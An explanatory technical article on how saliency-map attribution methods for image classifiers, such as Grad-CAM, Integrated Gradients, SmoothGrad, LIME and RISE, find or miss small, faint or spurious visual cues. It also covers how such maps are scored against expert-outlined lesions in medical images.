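# Finding small and subtle visual cues with saliency maps

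## What saliency maps show and what makes a cue subtle

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "horse" or "malignant". Developers train it on labelled examples, and training favours whatever properties of the images predict the labels. Any such property is a cue. The outline of a horse is a cue, and so is a stamp that one hospital prints on its X-rays. The stamp is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the disease. A classifier that relies on it can score very well on test images from the same hospital and then fail on images from another.

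Developers use saliency maps to catch this. A saliency map is a heat map that scores each pixel or region of a single image by its influence on the model's output. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. Saliency maps routinely accompany mammography classifiers. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, notes that when a map highlights the lesion, people take it as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer.

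### From a class score to a map

For an image $x$, a classifier computes a score, or logit, $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually use the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of "horse" can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. They found this while generating images to maximise a class's output, but it applies to saliency maps too.

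Their own map starts from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear. Close to one particular image, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. The plain gradient map is therefore

$$M_c(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

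with the largest of the three colour values kept for each pixel. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the score a lot, which is not quite what a developer wants to know. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that an important feature can saturate the score: its overall effect is large and its derivative at the image is small. If a watermark has already pushed the score for "horse" as high as it will go, making the watermark slightly paler changes nothing, and the gradient there is close to zero.

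SmoothGrad itself addresses a different defect. Derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so the method averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $\varepsilon_k$:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues got their clearest maps when they added noise of 10% to 20% of the image's value range, and saw little change when they averaged the maps from more than 50 noisy copies.

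Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with saturation. The developer picks a baseline $x'$, an uninformative image such as a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The pixel scores then sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Several sets of axioms single out this straight-line formula. But each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes, so the formula still rests on assumptions. The choice of baseline is one assumption that affects the scores in practice. The formula's first factor is zero wherever a pixel equals the baseline, so with a black baseline a black mark scores exactly zero, however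 heavily the model relies on it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. In theory, the pixels' relevances add up to the output. In practice, the denominator, which is the sum of the inputs' contributions, can come close to zero, so programs add a stabilising term and some relevance is lost. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found that a version that loses relevance in this way gave the best maps for one of their classifiers.

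*Grad-CAM* (2016) computes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer holds small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, forms the sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$, usually sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is coarse, with one cell covering about 6 millimetres in Jaheen's mammograms.

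Other methods alter the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one region at a time and assigns that region the resulting drop in score, $S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with the region covered})$. LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides random sets of patches, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which patches are visible. The regression coefficients form the map.

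SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a payoff among players. It averages what a feature adds to the output over every order in which the features could join. For two regions $A$ and $B$, with $v$ the output when only the named regions are available, the share of $A$ is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing) + v(A \cup B) - v(B)\big].$$

Real images have far too many pixels for the full sum, so programs approximate it.

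These methods can disagree without any of them containing a mistake. Suppose an image carries both a watermark and a date stamp, and either one alone is enough to bring the score from 0 to 1. Covering just one leaves the score unchanged because the other remains, so occlusion gives both a zero, while the Shapley formula gives each a half. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain that each method describes some mathematical property of the model, and that treating this property as "importance" needs its own justification.

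### Four kinds of subtle cue

A subtle cue is one that people easily overlook. There are at least four reasons they might overlook it, and what a saliency map can do depends greatly on which reason applies.

A cue may be as small as a timestamp. Zhou and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that prints one in the top-left corner of its X-rays. The centre's patients have cancer more often than those of a general hospital, so the timestamp predicts cancer.

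A cue may be faint. In the same authors' experiments with bird photographs, one planted cue (a cue that experimenters add so that they know what the model uses) was a vertical stripe in which 2% to 10% of the pixels had random colours. Lossy compression can cause this sort of damage.

A subtle cue may be spread out across the picture. Another of their planted cues blurred everything outside a circle, and another dimmed the centre of the picture. A person may notice that a photograph is a bit dark without ever thinking of the darkness as information about the bird.

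Finally, the cue may be the absence of something. If every training image of one class carries a watermark, a missing watermark predicts the other class, and a model can use that rule because it is valid within the training data.

Some cues are hard to sort this way. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks can predict a patient's sex and race from a brain scan, while clinicians generally cannot identify features that would let them do so reliably. A developer would want the saliency map to show whether such a cue is faint or spread out.

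A saliency map gives one number per location, so it can show where a cue is but not what it is. For the timestamp, the location is nearly enough, because the developer can look at the highlighted corner and read the date. For the noisy stripe, a correct map highlights an area where there may be nothing visible, and it doesn't show whether colour, texture or noise is responsible. Blur and brightness are harder still, because a correct map would highlight much of the image, much like the map of a model that uses the scenery. Since the dimming occupies the same pixels as everything else in that area, no assignment of numbers to pixels can separate them.

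When the cue is a missing watermark, a correct map would highlight the empty patch where the watermark would have been. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can hardly do that if the patch is dark, because its first factor, the difference between the pixel and the baseline, is close to zero there. Zhou and colleagues found that maps often marked a watermark's presence better than its absence. They suspect that the model detects the watermark and defaults to the other class when it finds none. They add that a method like LIME can easily hide an existing watermark but has trouble constructing a missing one.

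Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, use "subtle" in a different sense, for models that depart from normal behaviour on only a few inputs, such as a network that never saw a backpack in training. The cue behind such behaviour can be easy to see. In one of their cases, it was the class number, overlaid on the bottom right of the image.

### What a developer can check

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on the timestamp does not need a saliency map. Zhou and colleagues describe the direct test, which compares the model's predictions on pairs of images with and without the timestamp. Maps are for finding cues that nobody thought to list, and nearly every dataset may contain some. Unfortunately, nobody can check the map in these cases, because checking it would require knowing the cue.

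Heat in an unexpected place may also mean that the model has found a real sign that experts had missed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) mentions a classifier of gene sequences whose explanations picked out the motifs that mattered, which could add to biological knowledge. A spurious cue and a discovery look the same on a map, and telling them apart takes knowledge of the subject. Some cases lie in between. One of the classifiers that Bach and colleagues examined recognised boats largely by the water beneath them. Boats do float on water, so the cue is not an artifact, but this type of classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane" when Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it.

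A saliency map is faithful if it marks what the model uses, and plausible if it looks sensible to people. Jaheen warns that a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something elsewhere. Conversely, a map full of scattered specks may be correct. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the noise SmoothGrad removes may be central to the model's decision. Yet one of their tests of quality was whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background, so a map that correctly exposed a background cue would score worse. Zhou and colleagues object that it is not clear why saliency maps should be smooth, and that agreement with human judgement is evidence only of plausibility. Their objection matters most for subtle cues, since a faithful map of something people cannot see will tend to look wrong to them.

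### The horse and the watermark

Much of the hope that saliency maps can find hidden cues goes back to a discovery that Bach and colleagues reported in 2015 and Lapuschkin and colleagues retold and extended in 2019. Both papers compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that condenses the local textures and edges of an image into a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to it. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

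In the LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely in the bottom-left corner. When the researchers looked closely at that corner, they found a photographer's copyright tag. Similar tags appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed them, although the benchmark had been in use for most of a decade.

When the researchers then edited out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the image as "horse".

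The edits make this example convincing, but it supports less than people may take from it. The classifier at fault was not the deep network, though a deep network can apparently pick up the same cue. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes one, trained on the same benchmark, whose map for a horse image put high relevance on the watermark. More important, the map only raised the suspicion that the classifier relied on the tag, and the edits proved it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, have since found that maps mark a watermark nearly as strongly when the model had no reason to learn it. The tag was also about as easy to find as a subtle cue gets, being small, sharp-edged, usually in the same corner, and legible to anyone who looked.

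Even with a map, a developer may miss a cue that they could not otherwise see or did not expect. The 2019 paper describes such a case in the deep network. Bach and colleagues had concluded from this network's maps that it relied on the objects and ignored their surroundings. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, continued from the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Padding the images differently changed its output strongly. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this cue, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into clusters.

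## Choosing a map with fine enough detail

Lapuschkin and colleagues could eventually find the aeroplane padding because their maps marked it. But a map can also fail to show a cue. Each attribution method loses small or faint cues in its own way, and much of this loss is predictable with simple arithmetic. The figures below assume a 224 × 224 pixel input, a common size, unless otherwise noted.

### Shrinking the image

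Some detail is lost when the image is resized, before the model runs. Suppose a radiograph is 2,000 pixels wide and the classifier takes images 320 pixels wide. A spot 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 3 pixels, and its area falls from 400 pixels to about 10. A line 2 pixels wide shrinks to about a third of a pixel, so it blends with its surroundings and keeps only about a third of its contrast.

No attribution method can recover detail lost when an image is shrunk. If a mark has vanished completely, the model cannot be using it, and a map that omits it is correct. Cues that survive are harder to interpret, because a network may be able to use 3 pixels that a person can't recognise. It helps to lay the map over the shrunken image as well as the original, because the original contains detail that the model never received, and a viewer can easily mistake that detail for what influenced the model.

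### The Grad-CAM grid

According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a Grad-CAM map has the resolution of the layer that the developer selects. Enlarging the map adds no information. The usual choice is the last convolutional layer, which often has a 7 by 7 grid. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels. A square 12 pixels wide fills 14% of one cell and 0.3% of the image. The 14% figure applies only when the square lies inside a single cell, which happens in 43% of possible positions. In the other positions, it spans two or four cells.

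A cell can respond fully to a pattern that fills only 14% of it, but the map can't show where in the cell the pattern is. Even the best possible map marks a patch seven times the area of the square, and smooth enlargement can spread that patch to 64 pixels across. If a watermark and a horse's hoof share a cell, the map cannot separate them. In the radiograph, a 32-pixel cell covers 200 by 200 of the original pixels, and the spot fills 1% of that area.

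Smaller inputs make the heat map coarser. *MalariAI* (2026) classifies blood cells from crops of 64 by 64 pixels. The final block of its network produces a 2 by 2 grid, so the heat map of a whole blood cell is built from four numbers.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) computed Grad-CAM at four depths of one network. Some of the signs the network recognises differ only in how far a single finger bends. At the first stage, the map marked every contour in the picture, including those outside the hand. At the third, it had separate peaks on individual fingers. At the fourth, on a 14 by 14 grid, those peaks had merged into one region covering the fingers and palm. This last map was enough to confirm that the model relied on the hand rather than the classroom behind it, but it would not show a developer which finger mattered.

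Grad-CAM can also underweight a small cue because it averages each pattern's gradient over the whole grid. If a pattern matters in only one of 49 cells, averaging divides its gradient there by 49, so a pattern with a tenth of that gradient in every cell gets about five times the weight. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on this family of methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note that the average can miss localised evidence. The problem does not arise in networks that average the final grid and then apply a linear layer, because the gradient there is the same in every cell.

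Two variants, HiResCAM and LayerCAM, avoid the averaging by multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses both on aerial photographs of animals that are often small and low in contrast. However, it applies them to the last block of the detector's backbone, so the weighting improves but the cells are no smaller.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion lets the developer choose the grain of the map, at a price. If the image is $L$ pixels wide, the covering window $w$ and the step between positions (the stride) $s$, one map takes

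$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{L-w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

runs of the model. To guarantee that some window covers the whole of a cue $c$ pixels wide, the stride must be no more than $w - c + 1$. For the 12-pixel square and a 32-pixel window, a stride of 16 is short enough, and the map takes $13^2 = 169$ runs. A 16-pixel window needs a stride of 5 or less. With a stride of 4 it takes $53^2 = 2{,}809$ runs, so halving the window has made the map about 17 times as expensive.

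A window narrower than the cue leaves part of it visible, and that part may be enough for the model to make the same prediction. The developer therefore has to guess the size of a cue they have not found yet. No small window works for a cue spread over the whole picture, such as dimming.

Faint cues are also hard to detect because the covering patch is itself a new object in the image. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that black or single-colour patches on tissue slides don't resemble anything in real tissue and distort the map. If the patch alone moves the score up or down by 0.05, a cue that changes it by only 0.02 will not show at any window size.

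A faint mark looks similar to its surroundings, so LIME is likely to put it in the same segment as the background, and the two then share a coefficient. With 50 segments, each has about 1,000 pixels on average, so the 12-pixel square again fills about 14% of its region. A crisp watermark may get a segment of its own. The map will then look precise because of the mark's visual prominence (how strongly it stands out in the image), and the developer learns nothing about the model from that precision. Using more segments helps only up to a point, because each one adds a coefficient for the regression to estimate and so requires more runs.

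RISE, a popular random-mask method, hides a random selection of grid cells thousands of times. It then adds up the masks, weighting each by the model's output for the image that the mask left visible. Let $M_k(i)$ be 1 if mask $k$ leaves region $i$ visible and 0 if not, $S_k$ the output, $p$ the chance that a region is visible, and $N$ the number of masks. The score of region $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k\, M_k(i).$$

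Suppose the output is 1 when the region containing the cue is visible and 0 otherwise. That region scores 1 on average. Any other region scores $p$ on average, because when it is visible, the cue is also visible with probability $p$. At the usual setting of $p = 0.5$, every irrelevant region therefore gets half the cue's score.

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, calls this saliency misattribution and demonstrates it on a picture of a dog and a cat. As he raised $p$ towards 0.9, an empty region became harder to tell from the dog in the map. The cat's region was less affected, because the probability of "dog" fell whenever the cat was visible. Sakowicz expects the effect to fade as the number of masks grows, but in the simple case above, adding masks only reduces its unevenness, and its level stays at $p$.

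A strong cue still stands out against an even background, but a weak one may not. Suppose the output is 0.8 without the cue and 0.85 with it. At $p = 0.5$, the cue's region scores only 0.025 higher than the others on average. With 4,000 masks, chance differences in how often each region is visible give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.013, so among 49 regions, an irrelevant one will often score highest. Dividing by the actual number of times each region was visible would remove this error, but not the variation from whatever else each mask happened to show.

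Making the cells smaller to get finer detail requires more masks. The standard settings, which Sakowicz reproduced, are 7 by 7 cells with 4,000 or 8,000 masks, depending on the network. With more than 12 cells per side, each less than 19 pixels wide, he found the maps noisy unless he used more than 10,000 masks. Small cells also cut features into pieces that the model no longer recognises. In a picture of several goldfish, adding one dividing line through the highest-scoring fish made a different fish score highest.

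These settings come from experiments on large objects. In ImageNet validation photographs with a single labelled object, its bounding box covers 49% of the image on average, whereas the 12-pixel square covers 0.3%.

### Cues in the colour of the baseline

Methods that score individual pixels don't lose small cues to a coarse grid, but they can miss a cue of any size because of its colour. In Integrated Gradients, the multiplier $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any pixel that has the baseline's colour, so that pixel gets zero attribution. The pixel stays the same along the path from baseline to image, so it cannot have contributed to the change in the model's score along that path.

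A tiny model shows where the credit goes instead. It detects dark marks by computing $S = s - m$, where $m$ is the brightness of a mark and $s$ is the brightness of its surroundings, from 0 for black to 1 for white. For a black mark on white, $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, so $S = 1$.

- With a black baseline, the mark scores $(0-0)(-1) = 0$ and the surroundings score $(1-0)(1) = 1$.
- With a white baseline, the mark scores $(0-1)(-1) = 1$ and the surroundings score $(1-1)(1) = 0$.

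The scores add up to 1 both times, as completeness requires. The two maps are opposites even though the model and the image are the same.

If the mark is dark grey, with $m = 0.2$, the black baseline gives it $-0.2$ and its surroundings $+1$. A well-known map of a retinal photograph in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also made with a black baseline, is negative inside the lesions and positive at their edges. The network may focus on the boundary of the lesion, as the paper concludes, but if the lesions are dark, a model that simply responds to dark spots would produce the same pattern. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that a black baseline gives a dark retinal lesion almost no importance.

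Choosing another baseline colour only moves the blind spot. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) lets readers pick the colour and watch the matching pixels go dark. Inverting the grey scale of an X-ray likewise moves the blind spot from air to bone. Many programs subtract the average colour from an image before passing it to the model, which makes a baseline of zeros grey instead of black.

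The same article compares some less obvious baselines. One sets each pixel to the value furthest from its own, which removes the blind spot, but the resulting image still contains much of the original and poorly represents missing information. A blurred copy of the image gives more weight to pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, so it works badly for a soft, faint mark that blurring barely changes. Random noise will match some pixels by accident, so the article suggests averaging over many noise images.

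*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses expected gradients, a method that averages over baselines taken from the training images instead of always using a single colour. With this method, a watermark keeps most of its score unless most of the training images have it in the same place.

There may be no neutral baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) generated the image that each of nine ImageNet models treats as empty of information, and the images varied considerably with architecture and training. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that black, white, blurred and random baselines often give inconsistent maps. This inconsistency can help when looking for an unknown cue. Running the method once with black and once with white takes little compute, and no pixel can equal both. A developer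 can also plot the accumulated gradient without the multiplier, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats as a separate component. In the tiny model, this gradient is $-1$ for the mark and $+1$ for the surroundings whatever the baseline, so both show up, though the scores no longer add up to the output.

### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad averages gradients across noisy copies of the image, not across neighbouring pixels, so it does not blur the map in the ordinary sense. The averaging makes the map more stable. If the gradients keep their signs, random fluctuations partly cancel, and averaging 50 copies shrinks them about sevenfold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

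The common version drops the signs of the gradients before averaging, which makes weak cues hard to see. Without signs, fluctuations cannot cancel, so they add an even background to the map. If the steady part of a pixel's gradient is one fifth as large as its fluctuations, averaging with signs eventually recovers the steady part, but averaging without signs raises the pixel only about 2% above the background.

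The noise can also hide the cue from the model. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 25 to 51 grey levels out of 255, but a faint mark may be only 5 levels darker than its surroundings. If the mark fills a 12-pixel square, a model that pools all 144 pixels could reduce the weaker noise to about 2 levels and still detect it. If the mark is a hairline 12 pixels long and 1 wide, pooling leaves about 7 levels of noise, which is too much to detect it. The averaged map then describes how the model behaves on images where the cue is unreadable. Less noise preserves more of the cue but gives a rougher map.

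### Maps from earlier layers

A Grad-CAM map taken from an earlier layer has finer detail. In a 56 by 56 grid, each cell is 4 pixels wide, so the 12-pixel square covers about nine cells. But early layers respond to edges and textures of every kind, as the sign-language maps showed, and their maps are noisy.

RefineCAM, which Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, introduced in May 2026, tries to combine the detail of early layers with the selectivity of late ones. It computes a map at a chosen early layer $l$ and at deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

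$$L_{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L_{l'}.$$

A pixel keeps a high score only if it scores high in every layer. The method therefore cannot recover a region that one of the maps misses, as Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge. It also weakens secondary cues. If a watermark scores half as much as the horse in each of four maps, it scores a sixteenth as much in the product.

They measured the gain from refinement on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using ARCC, their own score from 0 to 1. ARCC combines how little of the image the map highlights, how closely the map matches a new one computed after masking the image with it, and whether removing the highest-scored pixels hurts the prediction more than removing the lowest-scored ones. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, refinement raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.51 on the network ResNet18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On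 Swin-Tiny, a transformer, the average fell from 0.15 to 0.07, and four of the five methods they tested got worse with refinement. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks. Scores varied a lot between images, with standard deviations around 0.3.

The gains hold for most of the combinations tested, but they are limited evidence about small cues. The comparison used each method's map from the earliest layer, which nobody recommends using by itself, rather than the usual last-layer map. ARCC also gives higher scores to maps that highlight less, so sharpening a map directly raises its score, and a correct map of dimming or blur would score lower. Domeniconi and colleagues built a test set with known answers, with coloured shapes, some of them very small, on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. They used it to choose between scores, but then ran the RefineCAM comparison on ordinary photographs.

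### Whether sharper maps are more faithful

A detailed map can also be faithful. Eshghi and colleagues compare several methods on one network using two standard tests. Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first and measures how fast the prediction falls, while insertion adds them first to an empty image and measures how fast it rises. LayerCAM and Poly-CAM, which can both combine early and late layers, improved the deletion results and stayed strong on insertion. However, the researchers warn that a finer map may just show the wrong evidence in greater detail.

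Different tests can also give conflicting results. Sakowicz replaced the square cells of RISE with irregular polygons, hoping to trace objects more closely. Over 50,000 ImageNet photographs, deletion scores improved by 7% to 8%, but the hit rate (the share of images in which the map's highest point falls on the object) dropped by nearly 2%.

The source of a map's extra sharpness matters a great deal for subtle cues. Detail from an early layer at least comes from the model being examined, but some methods take boundaries from the picture or from a second network. *Region-CAM* (2025) averages its map over patches of similar pixels, which could hide a faint mark just as LIME's segments do. Other methods use SAM, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, and Eshghi and colleagues caution that the resulting map partly reflects what SAM has learned. A lesion's outline may then be crisp because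 SAM can find it, even though the classifier relied on something else.

*Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines two kinds of map and shows plant leaves on which small scattered lesions and slight discolorations remain visible. The example is encouraging, but it shows only that the map is plausible.

Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues also review, may be more useful here. It keeps the same grid but explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes, $S_c - S_d$. Evidence that supports both classes equally cancels out, so the large object they share no longer obscures the small cue that separates them. On photographs of birds, Finer-CAM improved localisation for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM. The developer needs to choose a second class that closely resembles the first.

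The table gives best cases for a 224-pixel input. A "run" is one pass of an image through the model, and a "gradient pass" also includes the backward pass.

| Method | Smallest visible cue | Typical failure | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 pixel | A cue that has saturated the score gets almost nothing | 1 gradient pass |
| SmoothGrad | 1 pixel, if its contrast survives the noise | Faint cues sink into the noise | About 50 gradient passes |
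| Integrated Gradients | 1 pixel | A cue in the baseline's colour scores zero | 20 to 300 gradient passes per baseline |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | About 32 pixels (7 by 7 grid) | Marks a patch and merges neighbouring cues | 1 gradient pass |
| Grad-CAM, early layer | About 4 pixels (56 by 56 grid) | Marks edges that have nothing to do with the class | 1 gradient pass |
| RefineCAM | About 4 pixels | Drops any cue that one layer's map misses | About the same as its base method |
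| Occlusion | About the width of the window | The covering patch disturbs the model more than a faint cue does | 169 runs for 32-pixel windows, 2,809 for 16-pixel windows |
| LIME | One segment, about 32 pixels across with 50 segments | A faint mark shares its score with the background | More runs than there are segments |
| RISE | About 32 pixels at standard settings | Irrelevant regions gain score by appearing beside the cue | 4,000 to 8,000 runs, over 10,000 for cells under 19 pixels |

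## Scoring maps on small findings that experts have outlined

To measure how often saliency maps miss small cues, researchers need images in which the cues are already marked. Radiologists have outlined thousands of tumours, nodules and clusters of calcium specks, many of them small or faint, and a program can compare each outline with the map for that image. The score depends heavily on the size of the target, so a low score does not always mean a poor map.

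### Overlap

Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), compares the region $A$ that the map highlights with the region $G$ that the expert outlined:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the map's marked region and the expert's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 if the regions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. A small position error lowers IoU far more when the target is small. If a map marks a square of the right size but 3 pixels too far right and 3 pixels too low, the IoU is 0.91 for a square 120 pixels wide and 0.39 for one 12 pixels wide.

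Highlighting too large an area also lowers the score a lot. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) points out that a region $\rho$ times as large as the target cannot have an IoU above $1/\rho$, however well it is centred. In Qiu's chest X-rays, the boxes extracted from Grad-CAM maps had a median of 2.8 times the area of the radiologist's box, which limits the IoU to 0.36. For class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, the ratio was 5.9 and the limit 0.17. A Grad-CAM cell has seven times the area of the 12-pixel square from the previous section, so a map that highlights exactly the right cell scores only 0.14.

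Computing overlap also requires choosing how high a pixel's saliency value must be for it to count as highlighted. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested the effect of this threshold on 500 photographs of skin lesions. At a threshold of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad averaging had an IoU of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for LIME. At 0.7, Integrated Gradients fell to 0.05, while LIME stayed at 0.16.

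Aksoy computes the IoU at 19 thresholds and takes the area under the curve, which removes the arbitrary choice of threshold but not the effect of lesion size. By this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones. Some of that difference comes from the measure itself. The "small" lesions filled up to 7% of the image and the "large" ones at least 14%, so a map that highlighted the whole image would have an IoU of at most 0.07 on the small lesions and at least 0.14 on the large ones.

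### Hit rate and chance level

The hit rate needs no threshold because it only measures how often the map's highest point falls on the target. But when the map is coarse and the target is small, a hit is partly luck. Smoothly enlarging a Grad-CAM map puts its peak at the centre of the strongest cell. Even a map that always peaked in the best cell would hit a randomly placed 12-pixel square in only about 14% of images, because the square usually doesn't cover the cell's centre.

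Maps made of flat blocks can have the opposite problem. *Quantus*, a software package for scoring maps, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the maximum lies on the target. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels may tie. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead drew one of the tied pixels at random. This removed most of the advantage that LIME and KernelSHAP, another segment-based method, had over the other methods.

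A hit rate is hard to interpret without its chance level, the rate an uninformative map would reach. If the map's peak falls on a random pixel, the chance level equals the target's share of the image. The 12-pixel square covers 0.3% of the image, so a hit rate of 14% is almost 50 times chance. For a target that fills 14% of the image, the same hit rate would be no better than chance.

A chance level calculated from area alone can be too low, because many findings appear in predictable places. Qiu compared each map's box with boxes of the same size in other positions, such as the centre of the image. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, a fixed box met the criterion every time. A high score for cardiomegaly is therefore almost no evidence of the map's quality, since the heart is always in roughly the same place.

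### Energy lift

Jaheen scored mammography maps partly by how much more saliency each pixel of the lesion gets than each pixel of the remaining breast. Let $|M|$ be the area of the lesion, $|B|$ the area of the breast, $\pi = |M|/|B|$ the lesion's share of the breast, and $E$ its share of the saliency. The energy lift is

$$\lambda_E = \log_2 \frac{E'/|M|}{(1-E')/(|B|-|M|)}, \qquad E' = \frac{E + 0.01\,\pi}{1.01}.$$

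The second formula mixes in 1% of a uniform map, which keeps the score finite when the lesion gets no saliency. The score is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio.

The median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. If it received 5% of the saliency, it would have $5/1.3 = 3.85$ times the breast's average saliency per pixel, and the rest of the breast would have $95/98.7 = 0.96$ times the average. The ratio is 4.0, so the energy lift is 2.0 bits without the 1% mixing and 1.99 with it. A lesion covering 13% of the breast that received the same 5% would score about −1.5 bits, because its pixels would have less saliency on average than the surrounding tissue.

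A uniform map scores 0 bits whatever the size of the lesion, so chance level is the same for every lesion. The score also penalizes coarse maps less than IoU does. A map that spreads all its heat evenly over the one Grad-CAM cell containing the 12-pixel square has an IoU of 0.14 but an energy lift of about 5.8 bits. The maximum score still depends on lesion size, however. A map with all its saliency inside the lesion scores 12.9 bits for the 1.3% lesion and 9.6 for the 13% lesion, so Jaheen also adjusts for lesion area when comparing groups.

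### Chest X-rays

Most comparisons between saliency maps and radiologists start from CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays with outlined findings. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the study behind it, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which gave a human score to compare with the maps' scores.

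CheXlocalize tested seven attribution methods, and Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best. Even so, its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists' in relative terms. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9%, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (35% to 92%) because the test set contained few of them. Even when the network classified a finding accurately, its map could miss it. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, but the peak of the map fell on them only 36% of the time, compared with a hit rate of 93% for the radiologists.

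The team then used regressions to relate the scores to the size and shape of the findings. The IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest example of a finding. It fell by about 0.43 from the least to the most elongated, and by 0.26 from the most to the least rectangular. IoU favours large targets, so the metric itself accounts for part of the size effect. But the gap between maps and radiologists, who were scored the same way, was also wider for small and complex findings.

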